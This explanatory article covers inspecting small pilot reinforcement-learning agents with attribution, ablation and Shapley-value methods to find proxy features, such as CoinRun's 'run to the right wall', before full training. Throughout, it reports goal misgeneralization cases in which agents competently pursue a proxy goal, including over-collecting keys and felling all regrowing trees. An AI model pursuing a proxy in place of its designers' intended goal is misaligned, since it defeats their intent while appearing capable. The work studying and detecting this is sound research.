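# Inspecting Pilot Agents to Find Proxy Features Before Full Training

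## Proxy goals and the idea of inspecting a pilot agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward when its actions bring about what its designer wants. But the trained agent may pursue something that only coincided with the reward during training. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

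The moved coin has since become a standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain how an AI model can learn the wrong lesson from its training data. One proposed safeguard is to train a cheap pilot agent first, inspect it for the features it relies on, and correct the environment or the reward before the full training run.

### What the CoinRun agent learned

In CoinRun, the agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. Its policy turns each observation, a small image of the screen, into a probability for every available action. Training also produces a value function, which estimates the future reward from the current state, counting later reward slightly less. *Understanding RL Vision*, an analysis of one CoinRun agent, points out that this estimate amounts to the discounted probability of finishing the level, since only the coin gives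 a reward.

A randomized program builds each level, a method called procedural generation, so an agent cannot get by with memorizing a few routes. This version of CoinRun belongs to the Procgen suite of games, in which the program varies the layout, the graphics and the places and times at which objects appear, according to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The coin, however, was always at the far right. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) had made that a rule of the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with new levels. Their measure compares an agent's score on its training levels with its score on unseen levels from the same generator, and an agent that just runs right and survives does well on both.

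The coin's position is an environment factor, which means the designer could have varied it. The right-hand end of the level is a proxy feature because it coincides with the coin's position in training but may not later. Reaching that end is a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

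*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both failures with a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully and accumulated negative reward. The reward had been correct throughout training, so a better reward function would not by itself have prevented the error.

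Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test that compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. The first is a mixture of agents, each pursuing some reward function. The second is a mixture of "devices", fixed rules that map observations to actions without any goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low in the new environment and p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ) on average. In a small grid world with scripted trajectories, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's former location came from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that broke down into random moves. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge by behaviour.

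Behaviour needs careful interpretation, because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent (55.50%). Better avoidance of lava and monsters could plausibly explain the difference. It is also not obvious which proxy the agent has learned, since "move right" and "go to the end wall" would produce the same runs. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which favours "move right", although the value function's estimates were highest just before the wall.

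### Mazes, keys and chests

The same team built three more cases. In the first, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that always sits in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was placed at random, the mouse still went to the corner. Location did not have to be a perfect proxy. When the team scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, agents continued to use location as a guide until the region was quite large.

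The second maze removed position as a clue by placing the training goal, a yellow diagonal line, at random. The test then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way, the agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), so it favoured colour over shape. This is misgeneralization if the designer meant the goal to be "lines" but not if they meant "yellow things", and the training levels are consistent with both.

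In keys and chests, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless, and it occasionally got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. The proxy goal, collecting keys, was a means to opening chests, but the agent kept pursuing it after it stopped helping. Agents also succeed at collecting keys more often than at opening chests, which Langosco and colleagues suggest is one reason an agent might learn this proxy.

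They name two preconditions for all these failures. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. Almost any realistic task meets both. The outcome then depends on which of the available goals is easier for the network and training algorithm to learn, which is hard to determine from the environment alone.

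### From suspicion to inspection

Once a designer suspects that the coin's position is a problem, the fix is easy. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal. Suspecting the problem is harder, because a designer can randomize a factor only after thinking of it, and a game level contains many regularities that nobody chose.

In such cases, the training set is missing what *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls distinguishing levels. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best achievable true reward by more than a set amount C. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Non-distinguishing levels never provide a training signal against the proxy, however many the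 generator produces.

More data of the same kind will not reveal the proxy to the designer either. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a study of shortcuts in classifiers, restates the general result that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature will remain reliable. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge. Pilot inspection gets it from the inside of a trained network, which may show which features the network uses, and from the designer, who can say whether the task was meant to teach those features.

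The idea has a precursor in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, an early proposal to find out which proxies models tend to use and whether the answer changes with the capacity of the model. It also has a more ambitious current relative. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a programme called Interpretability Across Time, which seeks to estimate important properties of a model before its training is complete and to intervene on the learning process. Pilot inspection asks for less, but it still rests on a chain of five claims:

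1. The pilot has adopted the proxy.
2. Inspection of the pilot can find it.
3. The full run would adopt the same proxy.
4. The designer can turn the finding into a change of environment or reward.
5. The change does not merely bring in another proxy.

Each claim can fail while the other four hold.

A pilot agent may lack the proxy because it is not yet good enough at the task to have one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees that regrow more slowly when fewer are left. At first the agent rarely chopped any and showed no sign of greed. As its skill improved, it cut down nearly all of them, and it learned to chop sustainably only after a long period of near-zero reward. Inspecting the early agent would not have revealed a greedy policy, because it had not yet learned one.

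A toy problem provides encouraging evidence that inspection can work. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes models trained to classify strings of parentheses using data that fit two rules equally well. One rule required equal numbers of opening and closing marks, and the other required correct nesting. Some of the separately trained models followed the first rule and some the second. Their attention patterns (the weights a network gives to different parts of its input) on ordinary strings predicted which rule each model would follow on strings where the two disagree. However, the researchers knew both candidate rules beforehand, and the designer of a new environment does not. In CoinRun, where nobody had listed the candidates, a detailed published analysis found coins among the objects that contributed to the value estimate but did not reveal the proxy.

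The step from pilot to full run looks less reliable. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) revisited the yellow line experiment with over 1,000 agents. They shrank the maze to five squares by five and simplified it in other ways, which cut a training run from 40 GPU hours to about 40 GPU minutes. Their first agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as the agent from the large maze had, so up to that point the small maze was a good pilot for the large one.

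Then they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the sequence of levels. When offered a yellow gem and a green line, many of these agents chose the line and others chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this variation to the network receiving the screen image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, and each agent comes to rely on one or the other more or less arbitrarily. An agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for a little over half of the variation in its choice between the gem and a red line (R² = 0.56), so other factors matter too. In a further batch of 512 agents, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If changing the seed can change an agent's goal, a single pilot may be misleading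 even when it is the same size as the full run.

Small changes in set-up also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in custom mazes. Shape tended to guide the agents' choices more strongly than colour, the opposite of the earlier result.

Even if the finding is correct and carries over, a designer may be unable to act on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows the proxy in advance, but they do assume that the designer can train on levels that distinguish it from the intended goal once those levels are known, and that the reward is reliable there. In a simulator, the designer can usually create such a level by moving a coin. For an agent that will work in an office or on a road, the situations that distinguish the two may be impossible to reproduce in any available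 environment, or nobody may have worked out what reward the right behaviour would earn in them.

The last claim, that removing one proxy does not simply let another take over, can fail, and Alavi shows how for a simple linear classifier. Suppose the intended feature and each shortcut have a strength. On any group of inputs, the classifier is right when the intended feature plus the shortcuts that point the right way outweigh the shortcuts that point the wrong way. Randomizing a shortcut in training removes it from the sum. With an intended feature of strength 2, a misleading shortcut of strength 3 and a helpful one of strength 2, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 and the answer is correct. If the helpful shortcut is randomized, the total falls to −1 and the answer is wrong, because nothing offsets the misleading shortcut enough. The worst case across all groups never gets worse, so randomizing is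 still worthwhile, but a designer who tests only one group may see a decline. Agents are not linear classifiers, but the yellow-line maze also illustrates that fixing one factor leaves others open, since the goal's position there was random from the start and the agents settled on colour.

### Ways to make a pilot cheap

Langosco and colleagues trained each CoinRun agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took roughly 30 hours on one GPU. Several methods would use less compute, and they put different links of the chain at risk.

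An obvious way to save compute on a pilot agent is to use a smaller network. Cobbe and colleagues compared a three-layer network with a deeper one and found that the deeper network did better on unseen levels for every size of training set. A still larger version did even better. Because the coin never moved in these tests, they show a difference in skill but not whether the small and large networks had the same goal.

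Training for fewer steps also saves money, but the agent's behavior may still change with further training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, placed cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere at random in the rest. Their agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed reliably for the corner region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went directly to the cheese. Inspecting a pilot stopped at the middle stage would flag a proxy that the full run drops without intervention. Brown and Young, by contrast, found that agents trained on one goal object and then on another tended to keep a preference for features of the first object through the second stage.

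Shorter episodes can mislead in a similar way. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a game where agents collect apples and pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps did not, because they had encountered situations without monsters during training.

Training on fewer levels probably does the most damage, because it affects both how the agent behaves and how well an inspector can understand it. Cobbe and colleagues saw substantial overfitting in CoinRun below about 4,000 training levels. In *Understanding RL Vision*, agents trained on only 100 levels completed almost all of those levels but under two thirds of new ones. One such agent's value function rose so smoothly that the agent had apparently memorized the time remaining in each level. Two researchers also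 rated what share of each network's main features made sense to a human. Their ratings averaged about 20% at 100 levels and 84% at 100,000, though the article calls the scale subjective and noisy.

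## How attribution shows which objects a game agent values

The ratings of how many CoinRun features made sense to a human come from a 2020 analysis by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, which also supplies the basic tools for pilot inspection. Hilton and colleagues divided a CoinRun agent's value estimate among the objects on the screen, then edited the network to check that those objects mattered to the agent.

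They trained their agent fully, not as a pilot. Training ran for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as Langosco and colleagues later used, and the agent failed fewer than 1% of levels. Its network passes a 64x64 colour image through five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and then through three fully connected layers. It outputs the value estimate and a score for each of nine actions. The network has no memory, so the game shows the character's speed as two shaded squares in the top left corner of the image.

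Two design choices made this network easier to interpret. The researchers cut the original architecture from 12 convolutional layers to five, which put most of the object detectors in the third layer instead of scattering them across several. They also removed the connections that let information skip layers, so anything the later layers use has to pass through the third.

### Dividing the value estimate among activations

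The third layer produces a grid of positions, each with 32 numbers called activations, one per channel. A(x) denotes all the activations that an image x produces, and F denotes everything the network computes from them. The value estimate is then V(x) = F(A(x)), and attribution aims to assign each activation its share of that estimate.

A simple method multiplies each activation by the gradient of F, which is the rate at which the value estimate would change if that activation grew slightly. But this uses only the sensitivity at the current activations, and the network may have been more or less sensitive on the way up from zero. The method of integrated gradients averages the sensitivity over the whole way. It scales all the activations by a factor α, lets α run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the average gradient by the activations:

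attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, so each activation gets its own result.

The attributions sum exactly to V(x) − F(0), the value estimate minus what the network would output if every activation in the layer were zero. This follows from the chain rule. As α grows, F(αA(x)) changes at the rate Σᵢ Aᵢ(x) · ∂F/∂aᵢ, with the derivatives evaluated at αA(x). Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change, F(A(x)) − F(0), where F(A(x)) = V(x), and integrating it term by term gives the attributions. In the CoinRun network, F(0) was of the same order as the average value estimate, which made zero a reasonable starting point.

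Suppose a layer has just two activations, c for a coin and b for a buzzsaw (a stationary obstacle that the character must dodge), and the rest of the network computes

F(c, b) = 0.5 + 0.2c − 0.1cb

Here a buzzsaw affects the value estimate only by making a coin less promising. For an image with c = 2 and b = 1, the value estimate is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7. The baseline is F(0, 0) = 0.5, so attribution divides the difference of 0.2 between c and b.

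The derivative of F is 0.2 − 0.1b with respect to c and −0.1c with respect to b. At the current activations, these are 0.1 and −0.2. The simple method thus attributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the coin and −0.2 × 1 = −0.2 to the buzzsaw. These sum to zero instead of 0.2.

Integrated gradients follows the path c = 2α, b = α. The derivative for the coin is now 0.2 − 0.1α, which averages 0.15, so the coin's attribution is 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. The derivative for the buzzsaw is −0.2α, which averages −0.1, so its attribution is −0.10. The attributions sum to 0.20, as they should.

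Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1. In the example, this would give 0.29 and −0.11, so the sum, 0.18, is slightly off. They describe positive attribution as good news for the agent and negative attribution as bad news.

### From channels to objects

With 32 channels at every position, each frame yields thousands of attributions, too many to read one by one. To group them, the researchers sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play and arranged the attributions in a matrix M, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. Because attributions can be negative, the researchers split them into positive and negative parts and stacked these as separate rows. They then used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate M as a product WH of two smaller matrices without negative entries. Each row of H is a direction,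 a fixed mix of the 32 channels, and W gives the amount of each direction at each position.

Factorizing activations also works, but factorizing attributions gave more relevant features when the researchers wanted only a few. An activation can be strong without affecting the value estimate, and attribution accounts for both its strength and its effect. Each resulting direction consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the factorization in effect selected the most important channels. For one frame, four directions were enough to separate buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixed group of the agent and enemies moving right. The researchers gave each direction a colour and overlaid it on the game, with larger patches for stronger attributions.

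The directions from the factorization have no labels, so a person has to work out what each one detects. The usual technique for image classifiers is feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image strongly activates a chosen neuron. This can give a recognizable pattern for a classifier trained on photographs, but for the CoinRun network it gave featureless clouds of colour at every layer after the first.

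None of the many remedies Hilton and colleagues tried made a noticeable difference. They shifted the image randomly between steps, penalized extreme colours, changed the optimization target, and retrained the agent on randomly generated sprites or noisy images. They believe the game is so visually simple that the network can recognize objects by small arrangements of pixels. These shortcuts work on real game frames, but an optimizer that can produce any image soon produces ones where the shortcuts are no longer meaningful.

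They therefore used dataset examples, which are real frames from the agent's play. For each direction, they found the frames and positions with the strongest response and looked at the surrounding patches. They then wrote 16 labels by hand for one set of directions, including "coin", "left end of platform" and "short left-facing wall". Some labels remained uncertain, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

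A handful of patches may not show everything a direction responds to, partly because the factorization ignores where on the screen a response occurs. When the researchers instead picked the strongest example for each screen position, they found that the coin direction also responded to the speed display in the top left corner when the character was running right at full speed.

### Hallucinations and blinding edits

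The researchers used the coloured overlay to explain errors. They searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted, and found two cases where the network responded to an object that was not there. In one, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall activated the coin feature. In the other, it fell from 94% to 85% because the grey-blue agent, crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but the overlay gave most of the negative attribution to the agent's own figure. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

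These are plausible stories about hand-picked frames. To test the features more rigorously, the researchers changed the network's weights so that the agent became partly blind to one object. This is a form of ablation. If v is the direction for buzzsaws, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. With three channels and v = (1, 0, 0), for example, it turns (5, 2, 1) into (0, 2, 1). The researchers multiplied the weights of the following layer by P, so that layer could no longer read the buzzsaw direction. They made a second edit for enemies moving left and tested each version on 10,000 levels. For comparison, they also ran the original agent in a game where buzzsaws were invisible.

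| Percentage of levels failed because of: | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several objects or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit raised failures on buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% and left the agent's other abilities intact. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, though enemies can change direction during a level. So the labels were right in an important sense, because the agent uses the feature called "buzzsaw" to avoid buzzsaws and for little else.

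But the labelled direction carries only part of the information the agent uses about buzzsaws. Invisible buzzsaws caused failures in 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced only about 39% of the increase in failures that complete blindness to buzzsaws would have caused. Removing further directions in the same way raised this to around 50% before other abilities suffered. Since nothing in this network can bypass the third layer, the remaining information about buzzsaws must lie in other directions of that layer, where the factorization had not identified it. The direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" is one candidate.

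This limits what a designer can conclude from a pilot agent. If removing a suspect feature changes behaviour, the agent was using it, but if behaviour changes little, the agent may still detect the same thing in another way. The edits also start from features that the overlay has shown, so a designer cannot use them to find a feature the overlay missed. Correlations between objects can distort the attributions as well.

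### What stands in for a missing feature

Any attribution compares the network's output with what it would have been if something were missing, so the result depends on what replaces the missing part. According to *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a new version of integrated gradients, different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations. In the coin and buzzsaw example, if the path starts from c = 0, b = 1 instead of zero for both, the buzzsaw is present throughout and gets no attribution, while the coin gets 0.20. The total is the same as before, but the attribution no longer shows the buzzsaw's negative effect. A common remedy is to average over many baselines drawn from real data.

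Another weakness is that attribution to a value function explains only a prediction of outcomes. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes explaining such predictions from explaining an agent's behaviour or the outcomes of that behaviour. An object might raise the value estimate without changing what the agent does, or change what the agent does without affecting the estimate.

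Their framework, SVERL, applies Shapley values to all three. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. In the example with a zero baseline, if the coin comes first, it adds 0.4 and the buzzsaw then subtracts 0.2. If the buzzsaw comes first, it adds nothing and the coin then adds 0.2. The averages are 0.30 for the coin and −0.10 for the buzzsaw. Integrated gradients gives the same values here, though the two methods do not always agree.

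*ReShap* (2026) warns that simply masking features creates states unlike any the agent met in training, which makes the attributions unreliable. SVERL avoids this problem by averaging over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features, instead of setting unknown features to zero.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained neural networks to estimate these values. They checked the estimates in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact values, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. In a version with 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, training still converged in a manageable number of updates, but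 they had no exact values to check the estimates against.

An explanation network can also be trained alongside the agent, which could be useful for monitoring a pilot as it learns. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the network's error spiked whenever the agent improved quickly, but with ten or more it stayed relatively low. The features were entries on a game board, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would handle pixels.

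Attribution in language models can also target something other than a value estimate. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) describes applying integrated gradients to hidden layers with expected reward as the output, so the contributions of internal components sum to the change in expected reward. An inspector can then tie a feature to the reward the model earns, not only to a forecast of it. Interventions with different baselines suggested that the results did not depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

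An older approach for agents that see images is to alter parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred small regions of the screen one at a time and mapped how much each blur changed the agent's policy or value estimate. A map of which parts of an input affect an output is called a saliency map. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), later versions try to keep only the effects specific to the chosen action, or measure changes in the action's advantage, which is how much better that action is than the agent's average choice.

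Blurring one region at a time misses features that matter only in combination. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues instead train a second network, VisionMask, to produce a separate mask for each possible action. The agent should still choose its original action when it sees only the part of the image inside that action's mask, and should have no clear preference when it sees only the rest. A penalty keeps the masks small.

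Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments. In Super Mario Bros, the agent chose the same action from VisionMask's masked image as from the full image 95.9% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the best alternative and 16.9% for the method of Greydanus and colleagues. But VisionMask is trained to preserve the action, so it has an advantage on this measure. Filling the hidden pixels with the game's background gave better results on most measures than filling them with black, the average colour or a blur.

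As a more independent check, Zuo and colleagues removed a piranha plant that the mask highlighted, and the agent switched from moving left to jumping right. In a survey of 63 people, over 89% found the masks helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. This doesn't show that the masks were correct, since a convincing but wrong explanation might also seem helpful.

Attention maps built into the agent can be displaced from the objects they refer to. This happens when the map is computed from later layers of an ordinary convolutional network, because the windows that scan the image overlap. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, use non-overlapping windows at the start of the network and add a layer that weights each location. They tested this on 57 Atari games and found that the highlighted areas matched objects more closely, though they judged the match by eye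 because no standard benchmark exists. The method changes the agent's architecture, so a designer who wants the pilot to resemble the full run would have to use the same architecture in both.

### Testing attributions against behaviour

An attribution map can look sensible and still be wrong. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that nobody knows the true inner workings of a trained game agent, so there is nothing to check a map against. They cite earlier work by Atrey and colleagues, who altered Atari games to test popular explanations, for instance by mirroring the wall in Breakout, and found that many did not hold up.

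Maier and colleagues respond by building a system whose workings are fully known. They rewrote the Atari 2600 console as a differentiable program that matches the standard emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers can apply gradient-based attribution to it and compare the result with the real mechanism, such as the path from the joystick to the screen. So far the system has served as a demonstration. Researchers could use it to test whether an attribution method works on a complicated machine, but not whether it works on the network of an agent playing the game.

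*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) describes another way to obtain a known answer, by deliberately introducing the cause. In one altered version of CoinRun, collecting a coin sometimes carried a 10-point penalty with no visible warning. In another, a gust of wind sometimes pushed the character left as it jumped. A new recursive method assigned the loss of reward to the time steps where these events occurred, while SHAP and LIME, two widely used general methods, ranked irrelevant steps above them. The recursive method identifies when things went wrong rather than which object the agent was responding to, so it would supplement an object map.

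When the cause is unknown, researchers can still test whether an attribution predicts behaviour. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the attribution for each labelled object over a fixed set of frames. This gives each object a percentage share that they can follow through training. They mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network while keeping the total constant, and they repeat their key results with other methods.

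In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the bricks received about 60% of the attribution for agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which received little attribution, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN scored about the same as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so comparing scores alone would not have revealed the difference. The result suggests that a pilot should use the same algorithm as the full run, because agents trained with different algorithms can rely on different features even when the game, reward and network architecture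 are the same.

In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, that ball still received some attribution, and agents sometimes pursued it in controlled trials. In another experiment, a simulated human arm had to press the right one of four buttons. With the buttons in fixed places, the agent relied more on its sense of the arm's position than on vision. When the buttons moved by up to 10 centimetres during training, the share of attribution on them rose. This suggests that the first agent had learned where the buttons were instead of looking for them. But the agents trained with moving buttons also performed far worse (an average score of −4.5, compared with 76.4), so some of the difference in attribution could be because they had learned less of the task.

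The approach depends on someone labelling the objects beforehand. As Beylier and colleagues acknowledge, relations such as distances and speeds are harder to label.

A more direct test is to change one object in a frame and record the new value estimate. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, using Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. An agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. If the value function had only linked diamonds with reward, adding a diamond would raise the estimate even without the pickaxe. They took 3,483 frames from just before the agent collected a diamond and made versions with and without the diamond and the pickaxe. In 95.61% of cases, the estimate was highest when both were present. The comparison is imperfect because they replaced diamonds with stone, which the agent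 can also mine.

Naderi and colleagues also found that their agent uses its inventory as a proxy feature for how much reward is left. Each achievement earns its reward only once, so the more an agent has done, the less reward remains. The agent has no memory, but its inventory fills up as it progresses. When they swapped the inventories of an early and a late frame from the same episode, both frames had a lower value estimate with the late inventory than with the early one in 89.1% of 10,000 episodes. The proxy works in ordinary play but could mislead the agent in a level where it started with a full inventory.

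The same study includes a small example of correcting a reward after inspecting an agent. In 69% of episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava, usually from a state with a negative value estimate. Falling into lava carried no penalty, while each lost point of health carried a penalty of 0.1. A new agent trained with a penalty of 2 for dying did not do this, and it did better on the two hardest tasks, collecting a diamond and eating a plant. But counting how episodes ended would have revealed the problem without inspecting the value function. Inspection also didn't save much compute, since the new agent trained for 10 billion steps, as many as the inspected agent.

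Few of these studies are as small as a pilot run, but *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) comes close. Pandev trained five kinds of CoinRun agent for a million steps each on a single consumer graphics card, and each agent took eight to nine hours. Saliency maps from five checkpoints showed that an agent given extra reward for curiosity gradually focused on platform edges and collectible objects, while the maps for a DQN agent remained diffuse. Pandev compared these maps mostly by eye and did not alter the game to test them. The agents also trained on only ten levels, which makes overfitting likely, so their maps may reflect memorized scenes more than features that a full run would use.

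## Why the CoinRun attributions did not reveal the proxy

In the overlays from *Understanding RL Vision*, coins raised the CoinRun agent's value estimate, as one would expect of an agent that pursues coins. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* later tested the same published model on levels with the coin in a random place. Like that paper's own agents, the model ignored the coin unless it ran into it by chance. A designer who had treated this model as a pilot and read the overlays as a list of what the agent pursued would have left the environment unchanged.

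### The same tools with the coin moved

The team wanted to know whether the value function still favoured the coin while the policy ignored it, or whether both ignored it. They repeated the attribution analysis on levels where the coin had been moved, and the coin generally no longer received any positive attribution. They also recomputed the feature directions from play on these levels. One direction had clearly responded to coins in the original analysis, but now several had coins among their strongest examples, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team called this somewhat inconclusive. The network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but how it detected the coin seemed to depend on the surroundings.

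A plot of the value estimate over one episode was clearer. The estimate may have risen a little for the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

One episode is weak evidence, but the published paper added a larger comparison. Langosco and colleagues averaged the value estimate over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, while the estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. They tested their own agent, so the result does not prove that the coin attributions in Hilton's model were wrong.

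They also made attribution maps for their agent, using the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The signs of the attributions were hard to interpret because buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, so the researchers looked only at the size of each attribution. From the maps alone, they could conclude that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, but not that the coin didn't matter. They showed that by comparing images with and without a coin.

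### Hilton's reply

Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level. His comments were about what the missing coin attribution meant.

The published model had been trained on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the two shaded squares that show the character's speed. The test therefore changed more than the coin's position. The missing squares could affect the coin feature in particular, because Hilton and colleagues had found that it also responded to them. Hilton noted that weights for models trained on both versions were public, so anyone could check how much the difference mattered.

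The team had also used the altered levels to choose the feature directions and compute the attributions. The factorization keeps only a few important directions, so it might have dropped the coin's direction even if the coin's attribution had only weakened. The overlay would then have shown nothing for coins. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and measuring attribution along them on the altered ones.

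Even a real fall in attribution could have two causes. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers might give the same response less weight. Attribution multiplies an activation by the average sensitivity to it, so attribution alone cannot distinguish these causes. If a coin activation of 2 has an average sensitivity of 0.15, its attribution is 0.30, and halving either number reduces the attribution to 0.15. Hilton thought the real change was probably a mixture of both and suggested checking.

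He also warned against reading too much into the mixed examples. Because the method displays only the most extreme frames, a feature that gives coins a small weight can still have coins in most of its examples. For instance, all of the examples for the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contained buzzsaws, but during play the direction often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw on them.

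### Two objects that always appear together

Hilton and colleagues had already noticed that some attributions had the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. Their best guess was collinearity, meaning that two things occur together so regularly that training does not determine how much credit to assign to each.

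In the toy case used to explain this, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or it could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The effect in training would be the same.

To see why more training does not help, let c be 1 when a coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and let w do the same for the wall. The network adds ac + bw to its estimate, where a and b are the weights it learns. If c and w are equal in every training frame, the sum is (a + b)c, so any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. The gradients of the error with respect to a and b are also identical, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. Weights that start at 0 and 0 end at 1 and 1, while weights that start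 at 2 and −2 end at 3 and −1.

The solutions differ only when the objects appear separately:

| Weights for coin and wall | Change in value (%): both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 and 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 and 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

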